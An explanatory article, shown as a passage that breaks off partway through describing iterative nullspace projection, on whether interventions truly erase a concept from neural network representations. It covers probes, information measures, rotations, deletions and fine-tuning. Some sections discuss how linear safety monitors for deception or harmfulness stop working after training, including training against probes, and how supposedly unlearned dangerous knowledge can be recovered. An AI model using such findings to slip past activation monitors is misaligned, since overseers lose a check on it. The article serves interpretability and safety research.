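# Testing whether an intervention removes information from a neural network's representations

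## What does it mean to remove information from a representation?

Concept removal means editing a neural network's internal activations or weights so that the network no longer represents some property of its input, such as the gender of a person in a text. Researchers use it to reduce bias in classifiers and to test which properties a network relies on. Developers of language models have a related aim when they try to remove dangerous or private material from a model. In all of this work, it is easy to conclude wrongly that the information is gone, because a network can represent the same property in several places and formats, and an edit that stops one method from reading it may not stop others.

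### Representations, concepts and probes

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, computes one such vector at each layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word).

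*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, a running total shared by the layers of a transformer. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the token's initial embedding plus the output of every layer so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The stream does no processing of its own, so what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading a signal and writing its negative.

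A concept is a labelled property of the input. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) use grammatical number as their example in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*. After the words "The kids", English requires "walk" rather than "walks", so a language model has to track that the subject is plural to predict the next word. They draw a simplified two-dimensional representation in which the horizontal coordinate encodes which verb comes next (walk or go) and the vertical coordinate encodes number.

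Researchers test whether a real representation encodes number by training a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the concept from the vector. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, w·h + b, and predicts "plural" if the result is positive. In the two-coordinate picture, w points along the vertical axis. A frozen probe is trained before an edit and applied unchanged afterwards, while a refitted probe is trained from scratch on the edited representations. The two can disagree completely, which causes many of the problems with removal claims.

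### Two definitions of information

Shannon's information theory supplies the first definition. Let C be the concept and R the representation. The entropy H(C) measures the uncertainty about C before anyone looks at R, and H(C | R) measures what uncertainty remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

I(C; R) = H(C) − H(C | R)

If singular and plural are equally common, the entropy of grammatical number, H(C), is one bit. A representation that fully determines number carries one bit of information about it, and a representation independent of number carries zero. Erasure in this sense means that the mutual information between the edited representation and number is zero, so no predictor of any kind can do better than guessing from the base rates.

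Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that probing should estimate mutual information. Nobody can compute H(C | R) directly, but the average log-loss of any probe is an upper bound on it. Subtracting that loss from H(C) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound tightens as the probe's predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the best probe they can train, contrary to the common preference for simple ones. A probe's failure does not give an upper bound on the information, because a better probe might have succeeded.

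The second definition builds the limits of the predictor into the measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, motivate it with intercepted messages in cipher. Such messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but to a reader without that computation they are noise. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the reader may use. Every predictor in V must have the option of ignoring its input, which guarantees that seeing R never makes the reader worse off. H_V(C | R) is the lowest average log-loss that any member of V achieves when it sees R, and H_V(C) is the lowest it achieves when it sees nothing. The V-information is again a difference:

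I_V(R → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | R)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function. When V contains only linear probes, it measures how much information a linear probe can extract. For example, if grammatical number is evenly split between singular and plural, its entropy is 1 bit. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.2 bits, the linear V-information is 0.8 bits, even if the mutual information is higher.

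Most published removal results are statements of this second kind. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) calls a representation guarded when its V-information about the concept falls below a small threshold, and linearly guarded when the predictors are linear. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes an erasure method, trains a new nonlinear probe on the edited vectors and reports how far the probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the most common label. A difference near zero means that this probe cannot recover the concept.

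### Why the two definitions come apart

For language models, the definitions differ about as much as they could. A representation is a deterministic function of the text. If different texts always produce different representations, then the representation determines the text and carries exactly as much information about any property of the text as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues treated this uniqueness as a mild assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved a version of it in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). For decoder-only transformers with smooth (real-analytic) components and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, any two different prompts have different last-token vectors with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000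 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that were identical.

Because the proof covers networks at initialisation, an untrained network with random weights carries the same mutual information about grammatical number as a fully trained one, which makes mutual information an awkward measure. Training changes how hard the information is to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery of the input as a problem with a single correct answer that is difficult to compute. The difficulty can be modest. Given the vectors at every position of one layer, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the computed vector matches the observed one. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. However, the algorithm needs the model's weights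 and a search, neither of which is available to a linear probe.

Pimentel and colleagues found a gap between the information a representation contains and what their probes could extract. They compared BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. A word can be identified from its BERT vector, so in theory that vector is at least as informative about part of speech as the fastText one. But for Turkish, their best probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText, and BERT did better in just five of eleven languages. They attributed the contradiction to finite training data and called for a proper account of "ease of extraction".

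V-information is one such account, and it explains how deeper layers can make information easier to use without adding any. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on linear probing, considers a network that detects whether a photograph contains a lion. The answer is at most one bit of information, which the pixels already contain and later layers can't add to. Linear probes nonetheless predict the labels better from deeper layers. Xu and colleagues would say that computation has created usable information, just as decryption does.

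The amount of training data also limits what a reader can extract, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) includes it in the definition of extractable information. Accuracy alone can hide large differences in how easily a probe extracts labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a result by Voita and Titov in which a probe reached 97.5% accuracy on a real linguistic task and 91.9% on a control task with random labels. Transmitting the labels with the representation's help took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control.

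### Invertible maps erase nothing

The lion example rests on a theorem, the data-processing inequality. For any function g,

I(C; g(R)) ≤ I(C; R)

Processing a representation can lose information about the concept and can never add any. Suppose now that g is invertible, so that some function g⁻¹ recovers R from g(R). Applying the inequality twice gives

I(C; R) ≥ I(C; g(R)) ≥ I(C; g⁻¹(g(R))) = I(C; R)

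The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal as well. An invertible map leaves mutual information exactly where it was.

A rotation is invertible, so it removes no information from a representation. If the two-coordinate picture is rotated by 90 degrees, number lies along the horizontal axis. A frozen probe that still points along the vertical axis now reads which verb is coming, and its accuracy on number may drop to chance. Linear V-information is also preserved, because for a rotation Q the score w·h equals (Qw)·(Qh), so every old probe has a rotated counterpart with identical outputs. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) makes the same point for invertible linear maps in general, which preserve the information and all linear scores while changing the angles between vectors. A nonlinear invertible map, such as encryption, also preserves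 all the mutual information but can reduce linear V-information to zero.

Rotations matter in practice because the residual stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that, ignoring normalisation, rotating the stream along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would not change the model's behaviour.

The inequality applies to functions of the representation alone. An edit that looks up each input's true label and shifts the vector accordingly can add information, as experimenters do when they deliberately plant a signal. Attention layers also copy information between tokens, so if an edit removes grammatical number only from the vector at "kids", a later layer can restore it from another position that already held it. The guarantee that removed information cannot return therefore applies to the vectors at all positions taken together.

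### Which interventions can lose information

An intervention is any deliberate change to activations or weights. We can test each kind by asking whether someone who knows the edit could compute the original vector from the edited one. If they could, then by the argument above the edit has erased no information at that layer, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

**Steering**, which adds a constant vector c to every representation (h' = h + c), is the clearest case of an intervention that removes no information, because subtracting c recovers the original. A linear probe needs only a new threshold to perform exactly as before. A probe trained before steering and left unchanged can fail, because its score shifts by w·c for every input, where w is the probe's weight vector. If the shift is large, the probe gives the same answer every time. A steered model may well write as if every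 subject were singular even though its representations at the steered layer still separate singular from plural.

The usual formula for deleting a direction w, scaled to length one, from a representation h is h' = h − (h·w)w, which sets the component along w to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. This map is not invertible, but it removes only one dimension, so a 768-dimensional representation keeps 767. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a network writes the same binary value y twice, h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe no longer works, but a refitted one can read y from the second coordinate without loss.

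In exact arithmetic, the deletion may lose no mutual information. A model can receive only countably many texts, so their representations are separate points. The deletion merges two of these points only if the line joining them is parallel to w, which would almost never happen if w were picked at random.

Correlation between concepts is a more ordinary cause of the same result. In a toy example by Guerner and colleagues, "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. Deleting the axis for grammatical number, which is the correct axis, leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb still reveals it. Reaching zero would require deleting the verb as well. Guerner and colleagues therefore argue against using plain mutual information to judge success. They score an edit under an artificial distribution in which the deleted part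 and the rest vary independently, so that a correct deletion counts as correct.

**Weight edits and further training.** A weight edit may or may not remove information. Rotating all the matrices around the stream erases nothing, but building the deletion formula into every matrix that writes to the stream removes the direction at every layer. An edit to the embeddings can also remove a distinction. Nikolaou and colleagues note that if two vocabulary items have exactly the same embedding, prompts that differ only in those items have identical representations. If "he" and "she" shared an embedding, for example, no later layer could tell which of them the text contained. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, a model trained for any number of gradient steps still almost surely gives different prompts different vectors, even if the steps were meant to make it ignore a concept. Such training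 can make the concept very hard to read, which is a fall in V-information.

All of this assumes exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. Rounding, which Pimentel and colleagues set aside in a footnote, can make an otherwise invertible edit destroy information. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the representable values just above 256 are 2 apart. If steering adds 256 to a coordinate where singular and plural differ by 0.3, the two values may round to the same number. Nikolaou and colleagues report that their algorithm still recovers the text if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of competing tokens. They found no coinciding vectors when they reduced the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits, but this test doesn't show whether rounding activations after a large edit would make vectors coincide.

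Normalisation is the other way to lose a signal after an invertible edit. Transformer layers typically rescale the stream before they read it. Many analyses, including the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), absorb this step into the neighbouring linear maps. This approximation is harmless for most purposes but less so here, because a concept encoded only in the length of the vector disappears once the network rescales every vector to the same length. Adding a very large steering vector has a similar effect on everything else in the stream, because rescaling then shrinks the original signal too, perhaps so much that rounding erases it.

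### What may have happened to the concept

After an intervention, then, a concept can be in several conditions that a single failed probe does not separate.

| Outcome | What the edit did | Mutual information | What linear probes can extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Left nothing that any predictor could use | Zero | Nothing |
| Weakened | Shrank the signal relative to everything else | Lower once noise or rounding plays a part | Less than before |
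| Relocated | Moved the concept to other directions | Unchanged | As much as before |
| Redundant copy | Hit one encoding and missed a second that was there already | Unchanged if the copy is complete | As much as before, if the copy is linear |
| Re-encoded nonlinearly | Left the concept in a form that linear probes cannot read | Possibly unchanged | Nothing |
| Present but unused | Left the concept in place while later layers ignore it | Above zero | Possibly everything |

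Unlike the other rows, the last row depends on the layers after the edit, and it can accompany any outcome except erasure. A probe alone cannot establish it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, like earlier work, calls for interventions to support any claim about use. Conversely, a network sometimes keeps relying on information that is no longer readable at the edited layer. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, lists ways a visual cue can keep influencing the decision after linear removal: a nonlinear encoding, other units that also contribute, or downstream computation that has already incorporated the cue.

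Weakening has its own row because it is common in image generators. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) examined diffusion models (networks that generate images by removing noise in steps) after various methods had supposedly erased concepts such as "bicycle" or "cat". It decomposed the activations into learned features and restored some of them to their values in the original model. Restoring features that the edit had dampened brought the concept back in some cases. Restoring features that the edit had left intact brought it back by the required margin in only 3 of 67 audits. In the cases that recovered, the edit had weakened the concept, and the rest of the model could still use it to generate an image. The paper is more cautious and says the result does not prove that the model's readout of the concept was intact.

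How far an intervention protects against bias depends on what happens to the information. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the usual hope that, once gender is removed from the representations, a sentiment classifier trained on what is left will make predictions that don't depend on gender. This fails if the intervention only moves gender elsewhere in the representation, because the new classifier trains on the edited vectors and can still use it. Linear guardedness gives more protection, but a classifier with more than two output classes can in some cases recover the concept indirectly. When other features correlate with gender, no erasure method can settle whether the goal is to stop the network representing gender itself or to stop anyone inferring gender from the vector, which can require deleting occupation and many other features.

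In safety work, a frozen probe often serves as a monitor, for example for signs of deception. If further training happens to rotate the residual stream, the probe stops detecting those signs even though the model's computation is unchanged. A developer who concludes that the information was removed then has the same problem as before and no working monitor. A redundant copy of the information is worse in one respect. If the later layers read only the copy that the developer deleted, the model's behaviour does improve and it passes its tests, but later training could connect the remaining copy to those layers.

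A promise to forget data can apply to at least two kinds of data, the text users type and the training data in a model's weights. Nikolaou and colleagues address the first kind, arguing that stored hidden states are recoverable text and should fall under the same data-protection duties as the prompts themselves. They distinguish this from the Hamburg data protection commissioner's position that a model's parameters are not personal data, which concerns training data in the weights.

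An intervention may also be claimed to remove knowledge that a model acquired in training, but mutual information can't test this claim. A question about a dangerous procedure determines its correct answer, much as a ciphertext determines its plaintext. Any network that keeps the question distinct from other questions therefore has full mutual information with the answer, even if the network is untrained and has learned no chemistry. A claim that a model has forgotten something is really about whether the knowledge can be extracted, so it has to specify who is extracting it and by what means. For example, ordinary prompting may fail to extract knowledge that a short course of retraining can recover.

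## How can a relocated concept be told from an erased one?

A frozen probe can fall to chance after an intervention whether the concept was erased or only moved to other directions. If a refitted probe still recovers the concept, the intervention did not erase it. A map from the new representations back to the old ones can then help show what kind of change took place.

### The procedure

The comparison uses the same inputs before and after the intervention, since otherwise a difference between the probes could come from the inputs themselves.

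1. Run labelled inputs through the network before and after the intervention. Record both representations of each input at the same layer and token position, and set some inputs aside for testing.
2. Train a probe on the old representations of the training inputs, and check on the test inputs that it works. This is the frozen probe.
3. Apply the frozen probe to the new representations of the test inputs.
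4. Train a refitted probe from scratch on the new representations of the training inputs, by the same method as before, and apply it to the new representations of the test inputs.
5. Measure the angle between the weight vectors of the two probes.
6. Fit an alignment map, usually a matrix A and a constant vector b, so that Ah' + b comes as close as possible to h, where h and h' are the old and new representations of the same training input. Translate the new representations of the test inputs with this map and apply the frozen probe to the result.

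In step 3, the whole probe has to stay frozen, including its threshold and preprocessing. Researchers often standardise each coordinate before training a probe, which means subtracting the coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Recomputing those means after the intervention cancels any constant shift, which repairs the probe without the researcher noticing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base language models and applied them unchanged to later versions of the same models. It avoided this problem by keeping each base model's means and standard deviations.

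Recording both the accuracy and the AUC of the frozen probe also helps. Accuracy depends on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive input scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on how the probe ranks the inputs. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking.

The test inputs should differ from the training inputs in more than their exact wording. Tsatsos used a benchmark that pairs safe and unsafe prompts containing the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", and tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. Even so, a classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. If a refitted probe scores about 0.73 on such data after an intervention, it may be detecting only the wording of the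 prompt.

The angle in step 5 means little unless both weight vectors use the same units. A few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate the comparison. When Tsatsos left the coordinates unscaled, the cosine between the old and new directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within a single model, depending on which prompts were in the training set. For the main results, Tsatsos therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations.

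### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that a concept z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the representation has two coordinates:

h₁ = 2z + e₁
h₂ = e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe ignores h₂ and predicts +1 whenever h₁ is positive. It makes a mistake only when the noise pushes h₁ across zero, which takes at least two standard deviations of noise in the wrong direction. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

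Rotating every vector by 90° turns (h₁, h₂) into (−h₂, h₁). The frozen probe still uses the first coordinate, which now contains only noise, so its accuracy drops to 50%. A refitted probe uses the second coordinate and gets 97.7%.

Suppose instead that the intervention adds 4 to the first coordinate, which moves the class centres from +2 and −2 to +6 and +2. The frozen probe, whose threshold is still zero, correctly classifies nearly all the positive inputs but only 2.3% of the negative ones, so its accuracy is about 51%. It still ranks the inputs exactly as before, and raising its threshold to 4 restores its accuracy to 97.7%.

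Finally, suppose that the intervention sets the first coordinate to zero. Only noise remains, and both probes score 50%.

The table also includes a case in which the second coordinate was a noisy copy of the concept from the start (h₂ = 2z + e₂) and the frozen probe used only the first coordinate. The last column shows how the refitted probe performs on the representations from before the intervention.

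| Change | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUC | Refitted probe, accuracy | Angle between probes | Frozen probe after alignment | Refitted probe on old vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% | 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Rotation by 90° | 50% | 0.5 | 97.7% | 90° | 97.7% | 50% |
| Shift of +4 | 51% | 0.998 | 97.7% | 0° | 97.7% | 51% |
| Deletion of coordinate 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | Meaningless | 50% | 50% |
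| Deletion of coordinate 1, with a copy in coordinate 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 97.7% | 90° | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Only the last column distinguishes a rotation from a deletion that missed a copy. After a rotation, the refitted probe fails on the old vectors because the direction it reads contained noise before the intervention. If the deletion missed a copy, the refitted probe also works on the old vectors, since the copy was already there.

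Most real rotations are smaller than 90°, and a frozen probe can lose little accuracy under them. Let d' be the distance between the class means divided by the spread within each class, both measured along the probe's direction. In the example, d' is 4. If the noise is equal in all directions and the class difference turns by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the distance along that direction is multiplied by cos θ while the spread stays the same, so d' is also multiplied by cos θ. The frozen probe's accuracy in the example is then Φ(2 cos θ), which is 95.8% after a rotation of 30° and 84.1% after one of 60°.

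When both probes score at chance, the concept may have been erased. It may also remain as a signal too weak to detect or, if the probes are linear, in a nonlinear encoding.

### What the alignment map adds

Step 6 needs no labels, but it is not a fully independent check on the refitted probe. If w is the frozen probe's weight vector, its score on a translated vector is w·(Ah' + b), which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h' plus a constant. The aligned probe is therefore another linear probe on the new representations. When A and b come from an ordinary least-squares fit, it is exactly the probe one gets by fitting a least-squares probe on h' with the old probe's scores, w·h, in place of the labels.

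A successful alignment, like a successful refit, therefore shows that the concept is still linearly available. It does not show that the original signal moved, because the map will use anything in the new representation that predicts the old score. In the table, alignment restores the frozen probe's accuracy both after the rotation and after the deletion that left a copy.

Comparing the scores of individual inputs gives more information than comparing overall accuracy. After the rotation, the aligned probe gives each input exactly its old score, so it makes the same mistakes. After the deletion, it can only use the copy, whose noise is independent of the noise in the first coordinate. The overall accuracy is the same, but within each class the new scores are uncorrelated with the old ones, and the mistakes fall on different inputs. This check cannot detect a perfect copy, which would reproduce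 the old scores exactly.

Since the map needs no labels, researchers can fit it on large amounts of ordinary text, and the same map works for every probe trained on the old representations. Restricting the map helps to identify how the representation changed. If adding a constant b is enough to restore the probe, the representation shifted. If an orthogonal matrix is enough, it rotated or was reflected.

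The amount of data matters because the map is large. With 4,096 dimensions, each coordinate of the old representation requires 4,097 fitted numbers. If the map is fitted on fewer inputs than that, it can usually reproduce the training vectors perfectly even if the new representations are pure noise, so it has to be tested on inputs that were not used to fit it.

### Deleting a direction cannot move a concept at the same layer

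Let Ph = h − (h·w)w be the vector that remains after the deletion of a direction w. Suppose that a refitted probe with weight vector u recovers the concept from the edited vectors. Its score is

u·(Ph) = (Pu)·h

The right-hand side is the score of a probe with weights Pu on the original vector. Pu is u without its component along w, and that component doesn't affect the scores of the edited vectors. The weights Pu therefore give each input the same score before and after the deletion, so the information the refitted probe uses was already there in the same place.

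A deletion at one layer can't relocate a concept at that layer. If a refitted probe succeeds afterwards, it has found either a redundant copy or some other feature that correlates with the concept. A rotation Q can relocate a concept. Because u·(Qh) = (Qᵀu)·h, a probe along u after the rotation is equivalent to a probe along Qᵀu on the original representation h, and Qᵀu is generally a different direction from u. A probe that works after the rotation may therefore have been useless before it.

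Jiang's example of a value written twice, h = (y, y), shows that the result of a deletion can depend on which probe supplies the direction. Deleting the direction of a probe with weights (1, 0) leaves the second copy intact, so a refitted probe can still recover y. But a probe with weights (½, ½) is equally accurate, and standard regularisation favours it because it penalises large weights. Deleting that probe's direction gives (0, 0), which removes both copies. Two researchers could therefore train equally accurate probes on the same network, apply the same formula, and reach opposite conclusions about whether deletion works.

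If the copies are noisy, the refitted probe's accuracy gives a further hint. With h₁ = 2z + e₁ and h₂ = 2z + e₂, a probe that averages the two coordinates is right 99.8% of the time. Deleting the first coordinate lowers the best probe's accuracy to 97.7%. The edit has destroyed some of the evidence for the concept, but the remaining copy is still good enough for almost any use.

Relocation requires an operation that mixes coordinates (such as a rotation), further training that changes the weights, or processing by later layers. If a copy of the concept survives at the edited layer or at another token position, a later layer can read that copy and write it to other directions or back to the deleted one. Henry (2026) points out in *Geometric Evolution Maps* that when experiments measure success at the network's output, a deletion near the end has a mechanical advantage because fewer layers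 remain to reconstruct the concept. Researchers who edit one layer should therefore run the comparison at that layer and at several later ones.

### What happens during further training

Further training changes many weights at once, so it can rotate, shift and erase at the same time. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used linear probes at one layer to distinguish harmful from benign completions in two language models, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. In runs that refitted the probe on the same labelled texts after every training step, its weight vector turned by up to about 90° from its starting direction.

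The classes were still separable. Fresh linear probes had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90 on the fine-tuned models, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. These figures come from each model's best layer, which may not be the layer where the probe turned. However, in a sweep over all layers and training steps, harmfulness remained readable almost everywhere. The exceptions were some later layers in one type of run.

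In other runs, the probe stayed fixed throughout training. Its average score fell for both harmful and benign completions until most of the harmful ones were below its threshold, so it missed them. This failure resembled the +4 shift in the worked example, but in the opposite direction. The two groups stayed apart, so a newly trained probe could still separate them. The training objective in all these runs included the probe's score, so ordinary fine-tuning may well produce smaller changes.

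The later models that Tsatsos studied came from ordinary fine-tuning. Some were chat models, and others were trained on reasoning examples written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC of the frozen probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cos θ formula would give if the loss depended only on the angle. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes gave little weight, so it barely affected their scores. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it comes from four model families and the chat models did not show it consistently.

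A rotation of about 30° may also have nothing to do with the concept being tested. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and training on the reasoning examples rotated them by similar amounts. A researcher who measured only the safety direction could easily have concluded that the training had targeted it.

The scores did change, but the AUC does not reflect it. On a second set of prompts, the frozen probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models, using the same threshold. They ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before, which suggests a shift in the scores that a new threshold would correct.

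Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found something close to both relocation and erasure. Linear probes fitted to a model partway through training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant, as in step 6), fitted without labels, restored their original performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Full recovery also required stretching or shearing the representation along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions.

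With a different training objective, which pulled each representation towards a lossy reconstruction of itself, probes that Dingeto trained afresh also lost accuracy, while the model predicted text as well as before. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone. This is plausible because the objective directly shrinks any variation that the reconstruction misses. But the probes were linear, so the experiment measured only a fall in linearly usable information.

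*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that safety monitors lose performance when developers fine-tune the underlying model, and that retraining the monitors recovers most of it. The loss was largest for probes that detect private information in models tuned specifically for privacy. Someone who tested only the frozen probe might have taken this as evidence that the privacy training had removed the information.

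Some results fall between the two patterns. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks reduced a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting the probe raised the score to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 loss, but the paper warns against splitting the change into rotation and information loss. The remaining 0.072 may not reflect erasure, because the information may still exist in a nonlinear form or the concept may have become harder to learn from the same number of examples.

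The choice of token position can also change the answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how language models represent a text's authorship by transferring probes between base models and their post-trained versions. At the text's own tokens, the probes lost little separation, at most 0.15 in d' on average at every depth. At the position where the model forms its answer, they transferred only partially, and for one model and one set of newspaper texts they had almost no separation left. A test at the answer position alone would suggest that post-training had removed much of the information about authorship, even though the model still represented it a few tokens earlier in almost the same directions.

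### Forgetting in image classifiers

Researchers in continual learning, who train one network on a series of tasks, have long faced the same ambiguity. After a network learns a new task, its accuracy on earlier ones often collapses, which they call catastrophic forgetting. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the collapse comes from losing information and how much from moving it within the network.

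In one experiment, an image classifier trained on five categories of image and then on five others. The experiment compared ordinary training with three methods designed to prevent forgetting. Learning without Forgetting trains the network to keep giving its old outputs while it learns the new task. Elastic Weight Consolidation discourages changes to weights that mattered for the old task. Dark Experience Replay++ stores some old examples and trains on them again.

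| Training method | Accuracy on first task, before second | Accuracy on first task, after second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3% | 66.9% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 72.3% | 46.1% |
| Dark Experience Replay++ | 93.4% | 85.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 91.4% | 90.8% |

These figures are for the network's own classifier. Filus and colleagues also trained linear probes on the representations before the second task and applied them again after it, with and without an alignment map. They fitted the map on the first task's training images and evaluated it on test images. The map restored most of the accuracy the frozen probes had lost, so much of the apparent forgetting was a linear change in the representation. The recovery was complete only for Learning without Forgetting.

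The alignment map had an advantage here that it wouldn't always have, because a network that has just learned to classify its training images tends to give images of the same category similar representations. A map that learns to reproduce those representations therefore learns the categories indirectly, and its success means nearly the same thing as the success of a refitted probe. It shows that the new representations still separated the old categories, which rules out complete erasure.

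The accuracy that did not return could reflect lost information or a nonlinear change that a linear map cannot undo. Filus and colleagues tried replacing the linear map with a small nonlinear network, which generally did slightly worse. This makes a simple nonlinear change less likely but does not exclude a complicated one, and a more flexible map is also easier to overfit. In a longer experiment with ten tasks, alignment still recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it recovered somewhat less as tasks accumulated, except under Learning without Forgetting.

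Filus and colleagues also tested for features finer than whole categories. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation into many features of which only a few are active at a time, to identify features for the first task. They then trained linear classifiers to predict from the new representations whether each old feature had been active. The study counted a feature as completely lost only if its F1 score was exactly zero, and none met that definition. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, so a classifier that correctly identifies even one true case scores above zero. One feature counted as decodable with an F1 of 0.28. The absence of lost features is therefore weak evidence that fine detail survived, and Filus and colleagues acknowledge that very low scores may amount to forgetting in practice.

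### How much turning is estimation noise?

Two probes trained on different samples from the same unchanged network will have different weights. The angle between a frozen probe and a refitted one is therefore evidence that something moved only if it is larger than the angle between two probes trained on the unchanged network.

Henry measured such a baseline by studying how the directions of 17 concepts, including negation, sarcasm and deception, change between the layers of 29 unedited language models. For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of sentences, one with the concept and one without, and took the difference between the two groups' average representations at a layer as the concept's direction there. Henry then divided each model's layers into regions, each around a peak in how well the representations separated the two groups, and compared the direction at the start and end of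 each region.

The average cosine between the two directions was 0.285, or an angle of about 73°, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 combinations of model and concept. To estimate the noise, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and computed the direction separately from each half at the same layer. Across seven models, the average cosine between the directions from the two halves was 0.970, or about 14°, so sampling noise of that size can't explain a difference of 73°.

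Henry describes some weaknesses in the comparison. The split-half baseline comes from the layer where the concept separates best, but the direction at the start of a region is noisier, so the true baseline is probably lower than 0.970. Even so, a gap this large is unlikely to disappear. The average also depends on how the method divides the layers, because a direction has fewer layers over which to turn in a narrow region.

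Another reason not to read these angles as relocation is that the residual stream is a sum, so a direction can turn because later layers add to it while the original signal stays in place. Suppose the difference between the class means is (2, 0) at one layer, and later layers add (0, 6). The total is (2, 6), about 72° from the original direction. A probe on the first coordinate still works exactly as well if the noise there has not changed. Each of Henry's directions is also estimated separately at its own layer, so the angles alone are not enough to tell whether the signal moved or a second, larger one was added to it. Applying the earlier layer's probe at the later layer would help to tell which happened.

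A comparison before and after an intervention can easily include the same split-half check, which trains the original probe twice, on separate halves of the data, and measures the angle between the two versions. This angle can vary a good deal between models. In Gemma-2-2b, it was about 41° (a cosine of only 0.760), which is larger than any rotation Tsatsos measured after fine-tuning. In a model with that much noise, an angle of 35° between the probes from before and after the intervention would not show that the representation had turned.

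## What do linear erasure methods guarantee?

Deleting a single probe's direction often fails to remove a concept, because the remaining directions may still carry it. Linear erasure methods either keep deleting directions until linear probes fail, or calculate an edit that is mathematically guaranteed to make them fail. That guarantee covers only linear probes, applies to their average loss rather than their accuracy, and holds on the data used to fit the edit.

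### Deleting one direction after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The nullspace of a probe is the set of vectors whose weighted sum under the probe is zero. Deleting the probe's direction moves every representation into this set, so the probe gives every input the same score. INLP then repeats the process:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept.
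2. Delete the probe's direction from every representation.
3. Train a new probe on the edited representations.
4. Return to step 2 unless the new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

A probe for more than two classes has one weight vector per class, and each round deletes all of them.

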